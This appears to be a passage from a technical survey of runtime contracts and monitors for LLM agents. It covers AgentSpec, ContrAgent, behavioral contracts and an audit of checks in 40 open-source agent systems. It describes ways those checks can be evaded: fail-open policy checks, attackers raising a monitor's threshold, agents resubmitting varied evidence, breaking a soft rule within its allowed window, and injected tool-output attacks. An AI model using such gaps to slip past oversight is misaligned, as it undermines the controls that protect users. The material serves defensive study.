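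The Airlock stores each verdict and returns it whenever the agent submits the same object with the same evidence. In the worked example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays its agency a commission. The hotel gets a 5, and gets a 5 again when the agent resubmits it. Storing verdicts stops the agent from resubmitting an object until a model whose verdicts vary gives a favorable one, but it also makes a mistaken verdict permanent for that evidence.

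The protection is weaker if the agent can change the evidence. Suppose an expert wrongly accepts 5% of bad written reports. If the agent submits ten different bad versions and the expert's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce this risk.

On the 23 tasks that it could assess, the model used as a judge in the robot experiment confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completion claims and caught 70.2% of the false ones. If 26 of 100 claims were false, which is the rate for Claude Code over all 30 tasks, a judge with these rates would accept about 71 of the 74 true claims and 8 of the 26 false ones. About 90% of the accepted claims would then be true, compared with 74% without a judge. That is a substantial improvement for one extra model call, but about 8 of the 79 accepted tasks would still be failures.

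The calculation leaves out the tasks where the judge did badly. On six of them, including one where the robot had to play a tune on a xylophone, the final images didn't show the outcome clearly, and the judge rejected many attempts that had succeeded.

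## Conditions on sequences of actions

A goal check examines the state after the agent stops. Other requirements concern the order of the agent's actions. Suppose the shop requires the agent to email the customer a confirmation after every refund. This rule doesn't fit into the contract of either the refund tool or the email tool.

"The customer has a confirmation" would be false after every correct refund if it were a post-condition on the refund tool, because the agent can't have sent the email yet. Attaching the rule to the email tool doesn't help either, because an agent that doesn't send the email never calls that tool, so the harness never checks the tool's contract.

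The harness can solve this by storing the history as part of the state. It keeps a list of unconfirmed refunds, adding an order after each refund and removing it after the matching email. The rule then becomes an ordinary predicate, "the list is empty", which the harness tests when the agent tries to finish. RefineAct's list of established facts works similarly.

Rules about past actions are simpler than rules about future ones. If the agent must check the refund policy before it pays, the harness records the check, and the refund tool's pre-condition tests for that record. A rule about a future action also needs a point at which the harness stops waiting for the action.

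### Rules with a trigger and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, one or more predicates to check, and a response. One of their examples covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
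end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before each transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to approve. The check describes the situation to avoid, so it is the opposite of a pre-condition. If a rule has several predicates, the software responds only when all of them are true.

The trigger can also be the agent finishing its task or a change in the surroundings, such as a car detecting rain. Instead of asking the user, the software can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

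The rule language has no words for "before" or "after", but each predicate is a function in ordinary code that can read the user's request and the trajectory so far. To enforce the shop's rule, a programmer could set the trigger to the end of the task and write a function that searches the trajectory for a refund with no later confirmation. The rule would be easy to read, but the difficult logic would be in the function, where a mistake is harder to spot.

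### AgentSpec on code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent, then had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules for the same agents.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with risky instructions | flagged 333 of 422 programs | stopped 87.26% of risky cases |
| Robot with hazardous household tasks | prevented all hazards | stopped 95.56% of risky cases |
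| Self-driving car in eight traffic situations | prevented all eight violations | prevented five |

The 333 flagged programs are the total across the paper's 25 categories of risk. In two categories, the agent had left out the bug that the instructions asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected all 333 and judged 58 harmless, a precision of about 83%. All the instructions in this test were risky, so precision would probably be lower in everyday use.

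Without the rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable.

Evaluating the predicates took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.8 seconds. These times exclude any wait for a user to approve an action or for a model to reconsider it.

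For o1's robot rules, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two labels appear to be swapped. The text describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. The arithmetic fits this reading, because the test set contained 225 risky tasks and 215/225 is 95.56%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, their precision would be 215/303, or 70.96%, and about three in ten of the tasks they stopped would have been safe.

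The mistakes Wang and colleagues describe include rules that were too strict or too weak. Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. For the coding agent, o1 protected only the sensitive files named in its examples, missing similar ones. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five meters, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

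### Pending obligations

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, makes the order of actions part of the rule language. It uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary predicates. The shop's rule becomes:

always (refund → eventually confirmation)

The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must also be true. After each action, the software works out what the formula still requires, so nobody has to write code to track unconfirmed refunds. A model can draft the formulas from a policy document, and the system translates them back into plain language for a person to review.

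Right after a refund, the agent has a pending obligation. It has not yet satisfied the rule, but it can still do so by sending the email. ContrAgent therefore uses four verdicts. "True for good" and "false for good" are final, while "true so far" and "false so far" can change with later actions.

No action can make the shop's formula false for good, so the software can't use it to block anything. A stricter version requires the confirmation to be the agent's very next action:

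always (refund → next confirmation)

The table applies both versions to a run in which the agent tries to close the customer's ticket before sending the email.

| Step | Agent's action | "Eventually" version | "Next" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | true so far | true so far |
| 2 | Refunds 30 dollars | false so far, email pending | false so far, email pending |
| 3 | Tries to close the ticket | false so far, email pending | **false for good** |
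| 4 | Sends the confirmation | true so far | live: true so far; recorded: **false for good** |

Under the "eventually" version, the ticket closes and the email can follow. If the session ended after step 3, the pending obligation would become a failure. To help prevent this, ContrAgent reminds the agent of every pending obligation before the session ends.

Under the "next" version of the rule, the email must be the next action after the refund. If the agent tries to close the ticket first, ContrAgent blocks the attempt and removes it from the trajectory it is monitoring. The email then counts as the next action, so the agent has complied. In a recording of an agent that ran without ContrAgent, the ticket closed before the email was sent, so the agent violated the rule.

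A formula can easily require less than its author meant. If the agent refunds the lamp, then the bowl, and sends one email about the bowl, the "eventually" version is true because that email comes after both refunds. The shop would have to match each email to an order or count the emails.

One of the paper's own formulas has a similar problem. In words, the rule is that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. But the formula only forbids sending until a confirmation has occurred, and omits the condition about reading. It would block a harmless message from an agent that had read nothing untrusted, and a confirmation at the start of the session would permit every later message.

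### Live enforcement and recorded runs

ContrAgent writes a contract as two formulas, one for the assumption about the agent's surroundings and one for the agent's guarantee, so it can report which of the two failed.

In live use, the software can block a proposed call, redirect it to a safer one or hand it to a person. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a message with the reason and, where possible, the action to take first, such as checking the refund policy. It can also withhold a tool's result that violates an assumption.

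The same contracts can evaluate a recorded run, but they can't block any of its actions. If the assumption holds and a violation would be final as soon as it occurs, as with a refund above the limit, live checking and replay give the same result on the same trajectory. Under the "eventually" version of the confirmation rule, a violation can't be established until the run ends. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked, such as finding a permitted way to finish the task or giving up.

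### ContrAgent's experiments

The live experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
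| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judge model also blocked most forbidden tasks, but they prevented many permitted ones too. With the prompt, the agent completed 87% of the permitted tasks for procedures with one or two constraints, but only 18% for those with ten or more. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked just 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its verdicts don't depend on the model. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under every method.

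The contracts caught a smaller share of violations in recorded SOPBench runs than in the live test. They flagged about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and only 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the Gemini rate, they would have raised the share of forbidden tasks blocked in the live test from 32% to about 69%, instead of 98%. The paper attributes the misses to rules that the library lacks, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two tests. Perhaps the recorded agents made subtler mistakes. The contracts falsely flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 recorded models.

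Another experiment replayed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to steer the agent. ContrAgent blocked calls with outside effects if their target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and wasn't a legitimate target for the task. This cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the software took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real agent wouldn't have. A version with rules learned from the attacks cut the share to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.

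ContrAgent identified unsafe behavior with 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs. Most of the cases it missed depended on the meaning of a text rather than on which tools the agent called.

The last experiment used τ²-bench, which normally scores customer-service agents on the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. When ContrAgent also required the agent to follow the written policy every time, the score fell to 0% in every domain.

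That result depends almost entirely on one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude's successful runs broke it. Without this rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%, compared with 60%, 36% and 25% when only the final state was checked. Counting runs without violations gives a breach of etiquette the same weight as an unauthorized payment, so the rules need different weights.

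### Compliance as a probability

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, distinguishes rules that an agent must never break from rules that it may break briefly. The contract has four parts:

- Pre-conditions must be true when the session starts.
- Invariants must be true in every state. For example, the agent must not reveal personal data.
- Governance rules apply to every action, such as a spending limit.
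- Recovery is a list of corrective actions for when the agent breaks a rule.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft, and recovery applies only to the soft ones. A rule requiring a professional tone might be soft, because the agent can correct its tone in its next message.

Since a model's behavior varies between runs, Bhardwaj defines compliance with three numbers, p, δ and k. An agent complies if both of these statements are true for sessions that meet the pre-conditions:

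- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever more than a share δ of the soft rules is broken, the share returns to δ or less within k steps.

The shop's confirmation rule could be a soft invariant, "no refund is unconfirmed", with k = 3. The agent would then have three steps to send the email, a deadline that the "eventually" version lacks. But if the contract has ten soft rules and δ is 0.1, one of them can stay broken throughout, so the agent could leave every refund unconfirmed and still comply. Setting δ to 0 prevents this.

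Bhardwaj uses a short calculation to show the value of recovery. Suppose an agent follows the rules at each step with probability q, and recovers from a violation with probability r. Over T steps:

chance of no violation = qᵀ

chance that the agent recovers from every violation ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

If an agent complies at each step with probability q = 0.99, recovers from a violation with probability r = 0.95, and runs for T = 100 steps, it has about a 37% chance of committing no violation and at least a 95% chance of recovering from every violation. Bhardwaj describes this as a shift from unreliable to deployable, but the second figure measures recovery, and the agent still breaks a rule once per session on average. That may be acceptable for rules about tone but not for rules about payments. Recovery doesn't apply to hard rules, so to have a 99% chance of breaking none in 100 steps, the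 agent would have to comply at each step with a probability of about 99.99%.

The 37% figure also assumes that violations at different steps are independent. When several agents work together, a developer can multiply their probabilities of compliance only if violations by different agents are independent too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) keeps the definition of compliance but drops the assumption of independence between agents.

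Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. The agents saw the rules in their prompts, and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, judged each reply against 12 rules. If a reply broke a soft rule, the software asked the agent to try once more. Recovery succeeded in 100% of cases for the leading models, but in as few as 17% for the weakest. When a reply broke a hard rule, the software only logged the violation, so the reported compliance of 88% to 100% with hard rules reflects how the models behaved without enforcement.

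The comparison agents received neither the rules nor the corrections, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of checking the rules from the effect of telling the agent about them. The reported overhead of under 10 milliseconds per action presumably excludes the judge, because a call to a language model takes much longer.

### Loosening a limit after a violation

A system could also restore compliance by loosening the rule. For example, a monitor that triggers too many alarms could raise its own threshold until they stop. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that an attacker can exploit this adjustment.

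Their monitor measures how far an agent's recent actions differ from its usual pattern. If the difference is D and the threshold is τ, the safety margin is:

margin = (τ − D) / τ

Suppose D is 0.4 and τ is 0.5, so the margin is 0.2. If an attacker gets the system to raise τ to 1.0, the margin rises to 0.6, and the monitor rates the agent's behavior as much safer even though it hasn't changed. Marín and Chaudhary conclude that automatic interventions should only tighten limits or stop the agent. They argue for this but leave experiments for later work.

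The objection doesn't apply directly to Bhardwaj's contracts, because recovery changes what the agent does next but not p, δ or k. In the experiments, recovery consisted of asking the model for a better reply. The objection would apply if a recovery action raised a soft limit, such as the spending level that triggers a warning, and the definition doesn't rule that out.

An agent can exploit a fixed allowance too. With δ = 0 and k = 3, it can repeatedly break a soft rule for three steps and then follow it for one. It would break the rule three-quarters of the time and still satisfy the condition. A limit on the total number of violations per session would prevent this.

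Marín and Chaudhary's own design may be open to their objection. One component can only tighten limits, but another learns which threshold works best, with a false alarm penalized twice as heavily as a missed anomaly. An attacker who could provoke many false alarms might therefore lead it to choose a higher threshold. A safeguard restores fixed thresholds when the learning becomes unstable, but a slow attack might not trigger it.

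Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that a system that can only tighten its limits will eventually block legitimate work. An operator then has to loosen the limits, and should do so outside the agent's run, where neither the agent nor a customer's message can trigger the change. Song suggests keeping such limits in a separate file with its own version number, which several contracts can share.

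## An audit of the checks in 40 open-source agent systems

Researchers built most of the systems in the earlier sections to study checks. Developers of the agents people install have other priorities, and Weng and colleagues looked at what these developers check. Their October 2026 audit covers 40 popular open-source systems with 13.4 million lines of code, including Gemini CLI, SWE-agent and OpenAI's Codex.

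The audit examined 496 call sites, which are places in the code where a program sends a prompt to a model and uses the reply. These call sites have 917 outputs. About 48% of the outputs influence what the program does next or run as code, and 40% of these are free text. About 71% go only to the program or to another model, so no person sees them before they take effect.

### How the audit judged a call site

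The audit compared the contract that each call needs with the contract that the code applies. In this study a contract consists of pre-conditions, instructions in the prompt, and post-conditions, which the paper together calls constraints. The comparison took four steps:

1. The researchers' software described the model's job at the call site without revealing how the code handles it.
2. A model agent that saw only this description listed the ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them.
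3. A second agent that saw only the code listed the constraints already in place, with the file and line of each.
4. A third agent compared the two lists.

A proposed constraint had to come with a concrete example of a failure that could happen without it. It also had to allow all legitimate behavior and not follow from the other constraints.

The third agent gave each expected constraint one of five verdicts. The table illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical call at the online shop, where a model chooses the next tool.

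| Expected constraint | What the program does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is a well-formed tool call | Parses every reply and rejects malformed ones | satisfied |
| The tool is one that the program offered | Checks the name on the first attempt but not on a retry | partial |
| The amount does not exceed what remains on the order | States the limit only in the prompt | misplaced |
| The order belongs to this customer | Nothing | missing |
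| An unreadable reply leads to no refund | Refunds the whole order by default | conflicting |

Every verdict except "satisfied" counts as a gap, so this call satisfies one fifth of its contract. "Misplaced" means the program applies the constraint too late or too weakly.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. Two labelled items independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked every expected constraint without access to the code, and every comparison, but only a sample of the constraints the second agent found in the code.

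### Three levels of assurance

The audit also graded how firmly a program enforces each constraint. The table shows shares of the 5,017 constraints in the 40 systems, and the refund examples are hypothetical.

| Level | Example: never refund more than remains on the order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt asks the model to respect the limit | 22% |
| Code-checked | Code compares the proposed amount with the limit | 70.5% |
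| Capability-bound | The tool accepts only an order number, and code works out the amount | 7.6% |

At the prompt-only level, the program doesn't detect whether the model complied. A code check catches a violation if the check is correct and covers every route to the tool. At the capability-bound level, the model can't express the violation because it can't specify an amount. Removing a tool from the model's list has the same effect, and Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* does this with denied tools.

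Developers used a capability limit, the strongest level, for only 25% of the constraints that needed one according to the audit. They used a code check for another 40% and a prompt instruction for 8%.

The systems also leave easy checks to the model. Weng and colleagues found 268 constraints on the form of a reply that appear only in a prompt, although code could test all of them. In TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, one prompt contains an instruction to give at most eight market indicators by their exact names. The code tests only whether the reply contains a tool call, so a reply with nine indicators or an invented one passes.

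The audit found little sign that developers protect the most consequential calls best, as a reasonable developer would. In 18 of the 23 systems where the audit could make the comparison, call sites that influence decisions had no stronger protection than other call sites in the same system.

### Having checks and having enough of them

Only 26 of the 492 call sites with an expected contract (5.3%) satisfy the whole contract, although the code at 82% of call sites checks something both before and after the call. An audit that only counted call sites with checks would therefore overstate how thoroughly the systems check their operations.

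The 5.3% figure is low partly because a call site counts only if it satisfies every expected constraint, and each has about 5.5 of them. If programs satisfied 90% of constraints and the gaps fell at random, a call with five constraints would satisfy all of them only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The median is more informative but also low, since a typical call site satisfies one third of its contract.

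Over all 2,699 expected constraints, 63% have a gap. That total breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Share of expected constraints |
|---|---|
| Partial | 39% |
| Missing | 15% |
| Conflicting | 5% |
| Misplaced | 4% |

The usual fault is a check that covers only some values, conditions or routes. The gap rate is 47% for prompt instructions, 62% for pre-conditions and 72% for post-conditions. Post-conditions have the highest gap rate, even though code enforces 97% of the ones developers wrote, because they cover too few of the requirements for the reply.

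### Why checks of form are more common

Most code that handles a reply tries to make it usable. The audit counted 557 constraints that extract or clean up part of a reply, 479 that handle errors or retry, and 284 that test whether a reply fits a required structure. Only 114 test whether a value is on an allowed list or within a range. (Over whole contracts, code checks of meaning and of form are about equally common, but that count also includes checks that run before the call.)

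This is probably partly because formatting errors are hard to overlook. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) notes that a reply in the wrong format can crash a program even when its content is right. A developer sees the crash early in testing and adds a check. If a model proposes a refund on the wrong order, nothing crashes, and the developer may not find out until a customer complains.

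Checks of form are also easier to reuse because the same parser works for every call, and standard libraries provide one. To test the meaning of a reply, the developer has to look up a fact specific to the situation, such as which customer placed the order. Some constraints, such as an instruction to reason carefully, can't be tested in code.

These reasons don't explain every gap, because the program often already has the necessary information. Goose, an agent that users extend with outside tools, accepts tool names that it did not offer the model. It has the list of tools it offered, so it could check each name against it.

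Giving a model's replies a fixed structure prevents only some errors. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) describes programs that parse free text as if it had fixed fields, and recommends having the model's provider enforce a schema, which is a formal description of the reply's structure. The audited systems request a structured reply in only 59 constraints. A schema would guarantee that a refund proposal contains an order number and an amount, but an 800-dollar refund on an 80-dollar order would still satisfy the schema.

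### STORM and the word "No"

Stanford's *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* presents STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article on it. Before starting, STORM prompts a model to judge whether the topic is appropriate and to answer either "Yes." or "No." with one of four numbered reasons.

The code then tests only whether the reply starts with "No", and approves the topic if it doesn't. The table shows how this rule treats six possible replies. Weng and colleagues point out the problem with a lowercase "no" and a refusal, and the last two rows follow from the code they print.

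| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes. | approved |
| No. The input violates reason 2 | rejected |
| no. The input violates reason 2 | **approved** |
| I can't help with this topic. | **approved** |
| An empty reply | **approved** |
| Nothing about this topic is a problem. | **rejected** |

A refusal is the worst case because the program treats it as permission, and a model is most likely to refuse when the topic is clearly unacceptable.

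The condition should describe the replies that permit the article rather than those that forbid it. The program could approve a topic only if the reply is "yes", ignoring capitals and punctuation, and otherwise ask again or reject the topic. This would occasionally cause a false alarm when the model approves a topic in other words. The program would still accept a wrong "Yes." because it cannot judge the topic independently.

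If the request to the model raises an error, STORM's code reports that the topic is inappropriate, so the gate fails closed. However, it fails open when the model's reply is unexpected. The developers evidently thought about a broken connection but not about a reply that doesn't follow the requested format.

### Gemini CLI's optional policy check

Gemini CLI contains a check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model has to answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The function that handles the answer has six return paths, and five of them allow the call. This simplified version shows four:

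```
the request to the model fails   → allow
the reply is empty               → allow
the reply cannot be parsed       → allow
the reply can be parsed          → follow the model's answer
```

Only the last path can stop a call. If a tool has no policy, the program continues and sends the model an empty policy to check the call against.

Two later parts of the program are meant to catch a broken check by blocking the tool call if a checker raises an error. But the policy function turns every failure into an ordinary "allow", so the error never reaches them. They would work if the function passed the error on or returned a separate verdict of "unknown".

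Gemini CLI's settings page lists a feature that fits the audit's description, though the audit doesn't name the setting. The feature is off by default, and the page describes it as an additional layer of protection against unintended actions. Letting such a layer fail open can be justified, because users still have the protections they had without it, and a short outage doesn't stop their work. The weakness is that the program records a failed check and a real approval as the same result. A user who relies on the extra layer may approve calls more readily than before, even while the layer isn't working.

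Gemini CLI does the opposite in a similar case under its main rules for tools. When a rule requires the user's approval and no user is present, the program treats the rule as a denial.

Google Cloud's model-based policy check for customer-service agents has a `fail_open` setting that lets developers choose whether the conversation continues after an error in the check. This at least makes the decision visible. The product skips the check for short messages by default, although a short message can contain an important request.

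### Checks that cover one route

Even a correct check is inadequate if the agent can reach the same operation another way. SWE-agent requires the model to propose exactly one action per reply, but enforces this only when the reply arrives as a function call. The developers of gpt-researcher, a tool that writes research reports, fixed a security problem by cleaning the model's text in two display components, but did not apply the fix to a third component that shows similar text.

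A program can also compute the right verdict and fail to act on it. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, a policy component denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs the click never reads the denial. Gemini CLI has a milder form of this problem. Users can write policy files for a single project, but the program ignores them, as its documentation warns.

Another survey suggests that the conditions for such gaps are common. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. In 152 of them, an agent can do similar things in several ways, such as changing a file with an editing tool, a shell command or a plug-in. Of these 152 projects, 93% have some form of approval or authorization and 70% have a sandbox or other isolation. They recorded whether a control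 was present, not whether it worked or covered every route, so these percentages are more like the audit's 82% than its 5.3%. Only eight of the 157 projects had tests that use hostile text to try to steer the agent. The survey and the audit both include Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenHands.

### What the gaps led to

Weng and colleagues then traced which of the 1,697 gaps could cause a security problem. They did this part by hand.

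| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Gaps between expected and actual contracts | 1,697 |
| Gaps on outputs where a bad reply could do harm | 290 |
| Gaps whose missing constraint would block or narrow the route to that harm | 114 |
| Separate mechanisms behind those 114 gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that the researchers triggered | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms where a fix stopped the original case | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms that a fix closed completely | 23 |

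Most gaps had no security effect. In 716 cases, the fault came before the model's reply and did not change what the program did with it. In another 303, a separate check stopped the bad value later. The researchers also excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or poor work. For example, STORM can write an empty section into an article, which is a failure for the user but not a security problem. The audit doesn't measure how often gaps cause such failures.

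The gaps fall almost entirely into ten patterns. In the table, the last column counts the gaps from the third row above.

| What the program lacks | Gaps | Gaps on a route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| A check on what goes into the call | 330 | 3 |
| A check on the content of the reply | 253 | 20 |
| A complete check of the reply's format | 249 | 11 |
| Complete instructions in the prompt | 242 | 8 |
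| Rejection of invalid replies (fail-open) | 146 | 1 |
| A check that the proposed action was on offer | 138 | 23 |
| The same check on every route | 101 | 23 |
| Correct assembly of the prompt, with outside text marked off | 93 | 12 |
| A limit on the model's tools | 90 | 10 |
| A code check for a rule stated in the prompt | 43 | 2 |

A developer with limited time should therefore start by checking that each action was one of those offered and that every route has the same check. Missing these checks accounts for 14% of the gaps but 40% of those on a route to harm. Fail-open handling was less harmful than the Gemini CLI example might suggest, with one such gap out of 146. It could matter more during an outage at the model's provider, which the tests did not simulate.

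To trigger a mechanism, the researchers usually had to get a real model to produce the bad reply. They tried up to ten wordings per mechanism, stopped at the first that worked, and repeated it five times. Some failures occurred without an attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, a system that chooses among other AI models to carry out a task, picked a model that was not on its list of candidates, because the language model had invented an identifier that happened to exist elsewhere in the catalog.

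The 38 successes show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of each system's usual model. Of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, 15 did not because the model or its provider's safety software refused to produce the bad value. The program would have acted on that value, so a developer who switches to a model that produces it could lose this protection without changing any code.

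The fixes ranged from 1 to 366 lines, and each one enforced the missing constraint. The original case then failed for all 38 mechanisms, and a variation of it failed for 35. The researchers judged 23 mechanisms completely closed. Most of the other 15 needed something a small patch can't provide, such as a judgment about the meaning of a text or a stronger sandbox. The existing unit tests could run offline for 19 of the patched mechanisms. All of these tests passed, so those 19 fixes did not break anything that the developers test for.

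Three fixes only added a label to the prompt marking outside text as untrusted. The label removed the problem in one case and made no difference in another. In the third, the model had not misbehaved even without the label.

### How demanding the expected contracts are

The audit checked these systems against contracts that their developers never wrote down. A model derived the contracts afterwards, and the gap rate depends on how many constraints it included. If a program enforces three constraints, the gap rate is 25% when the contract contains those three and one more, but 63% when it contains those three and five more.

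Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might expect slightly different constraints. They reply that the three tests for admitting a constraint keep the contracts small, and that two reviewers who could not see the code agreed closely on whether each constraint was justified (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also cite the tests on running systems, in which some of the missing constraints had real consequences.

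The audit also addresses the possibility that the contracts copied the code, since the software that described each call's job had access to the code. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as revealing too much, and excluding them changes the gap rate by less than one percentage point. Also, 15% of the expected constraints have no counterpart in the code, so these could not have been copied from it.

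That last argument addresses the risk that contracts copied from the code would make the gap rate too low, but the main doubt is that the contracts are too strict and make it too high. The admission tests address this doubt more directly, but the first is easy to pass. It requires an example of a failure that could happen, without evidence that the failure is likely or harmful, and a careful programmer may decide not to guard against a rare and harmless one. The reviewers' agreement shows that two of the researchers applied the same standard, but it doesn't show that the systems' developers would accept that standard.

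The gap rate depends heavily on how partial checks are counted. If every partly enforced constraint counted as satisfied, the rate would fall from 63% to 24%. That would be too generous, because some of the worst failures came from checks that covered only one route.

Comparisons within the audit are less sensitive to this problem because the same method produced all the contracts. Call sites that influence decisions have a gap rate of 61%, compared with 66% for the others. A stricter or more lenient auditor would probably move both figures in the same direction, and the small difference would still suggest that developers don't protect important calls much better than other calls.

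The developers' judgment would be a better test. The researchers privately reported all 38 triggered mechanisms to the maintainers, with patches. A maintainer who accepts a patch agrees, in effect, that the constraint was necessary. But these 38 mechanisms account for only 68 of the 1,697 gaps, and they are the ones a maintainer is most likely to take seriously.

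## Recording the results of checks

Gemini CLI's optional policy check returns an approval when it malfunctions, so nobody could tell malfunctions from real approvals in a log of its results. A useful log records them differently and includes enough detail for a person to work out each verdict again.

### What one record contains

A record of a check should include the operation with its arguments, the condition and its version, the values the harness read and when it read them, the verdict, the response, and a link to the trajectory. The table gives three records from the online shop. In the first, the harness checks a 30-dollar refund against the order's limit. In the second, the tool has paid that refund twice. In the third, the database doesn't respond.

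| Field | Passed check | Failed check | Unknown verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | refund(order 1042, 30) | refund(order 1042, 30) | refund(order 1043, 25) |
| Condition | Before: amount ≤ total − refunded | After: the ledger has exactly one new entry for this order, equal to the amount | Before: amount ≤ total − refunded |
| Version | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Values read | total 80, refunded 0 | two new entries, 30 and 30 | none, timeout after 5 s |
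| Time of reading | 10:00:01 | 10:00:04 | 10:07:30 |
| Verdict | true | **false** | **unknown** |
| Response | ran the call | paused the agent, alerted staff | blocked the call |
| Trajectory | run 77, step 4 | run 77, step 4 | run 81, step 3 |

Recording the condition's version matters because a stricter condition raises more alarms even if the agent behaves as before. Recording when the check read its data helps staff find refunds that went wrong between the check and the action.

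The response needs its own field because the harness may not follow the verdict. In Skyvern, the clicking code ignored the policy component's denial, so someone reading a log with only verdicts could conclude that the software had stopped the click. The code that runs or blocks the call should therefore fill in the response field.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) puts the results of checks in the trajectory itself. Each step's record holds the agent and its role, the action, the reply, links to supporting evidence, the contracts that the software checked, and a verdict. The verdict lists the violated contracts, their severity and the response to them, such as a retry or a block. The contracts that passed are those that were checked but not listed as violated. However, a contract returns only 0 or 1, so it cannot return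 "unknown", and the record has no separate field for a contract's version. The paper describes a method and leaves the experiments to later work.

### Why passes and skipped checks belong in the log

Many programs log only errors, which isn't enough. The table shows why, using hypothetical numbers for three conditions that the shop should test after each of 10,200 refunds.

| Condition after the refund | True | False | Unknown | Did not run |
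|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger has exactly one new entry | 10,000 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| The order's total has not changed | 10,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The refunded amount is at most the total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,200 |

A log of violations alone would contain 120 entries for the first condition and none for the other two. It would not show that the second check has run every time without finding a violation, while the third has never run, perhaps because somebody misspelled the tool's name in a settings file.

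Calculating a violation rate from the 120 entries also requires the number of passes. Among the 10,120 refunds with a definite verdict, the violation rate for the first condition is 120/10,120, or 1.2%. The other 80 refunds could all be sound or all be faulty, so the rate over all 10,200 lies between 1.2% and 2.0%. If the database fails most often when the shop is busy, and the tool also makes more mistakes then, the true rate may well be near the top of that range.

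A harness that deliberately skips a check, as Google Cloud's product does for short messages, can log the skip with a reason. But it can't log a refund that the agent makes without going through the harness. The shop can find such refunds only by comparing the log with a list from another source, such as the provider's statement, and looking for refunds that have no matching record.

### Estimating misses from logged passes

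Logged passes also let the shop measure how often the check misses a failure. Suppose staff draw 500 of the 10,000 passes for the ledger condition at random and compare each refund with the bank statement. Three turn out to be double payments. The estimate for all the passes is:

10,000 × 3/500 = 60 misses

A different sample might have contained one failure or six, so the estimate needs an interval. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, gives a 95% interval of 0.12% to 1.74% for the true miss rate, or 12 to 174 misses among the 10,000 passes. A sample of 500 would contain three or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit.

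This interval is wide, but it shows that the check misses some double payments and probably doesn't miss several hundred. With 12 failures in a sample four times as large (2,000), the estimate would still be 60, but the interval would narrow to about 31 to 105. Even a sample of 500 with no failures would be consistent with more than 70 misses.

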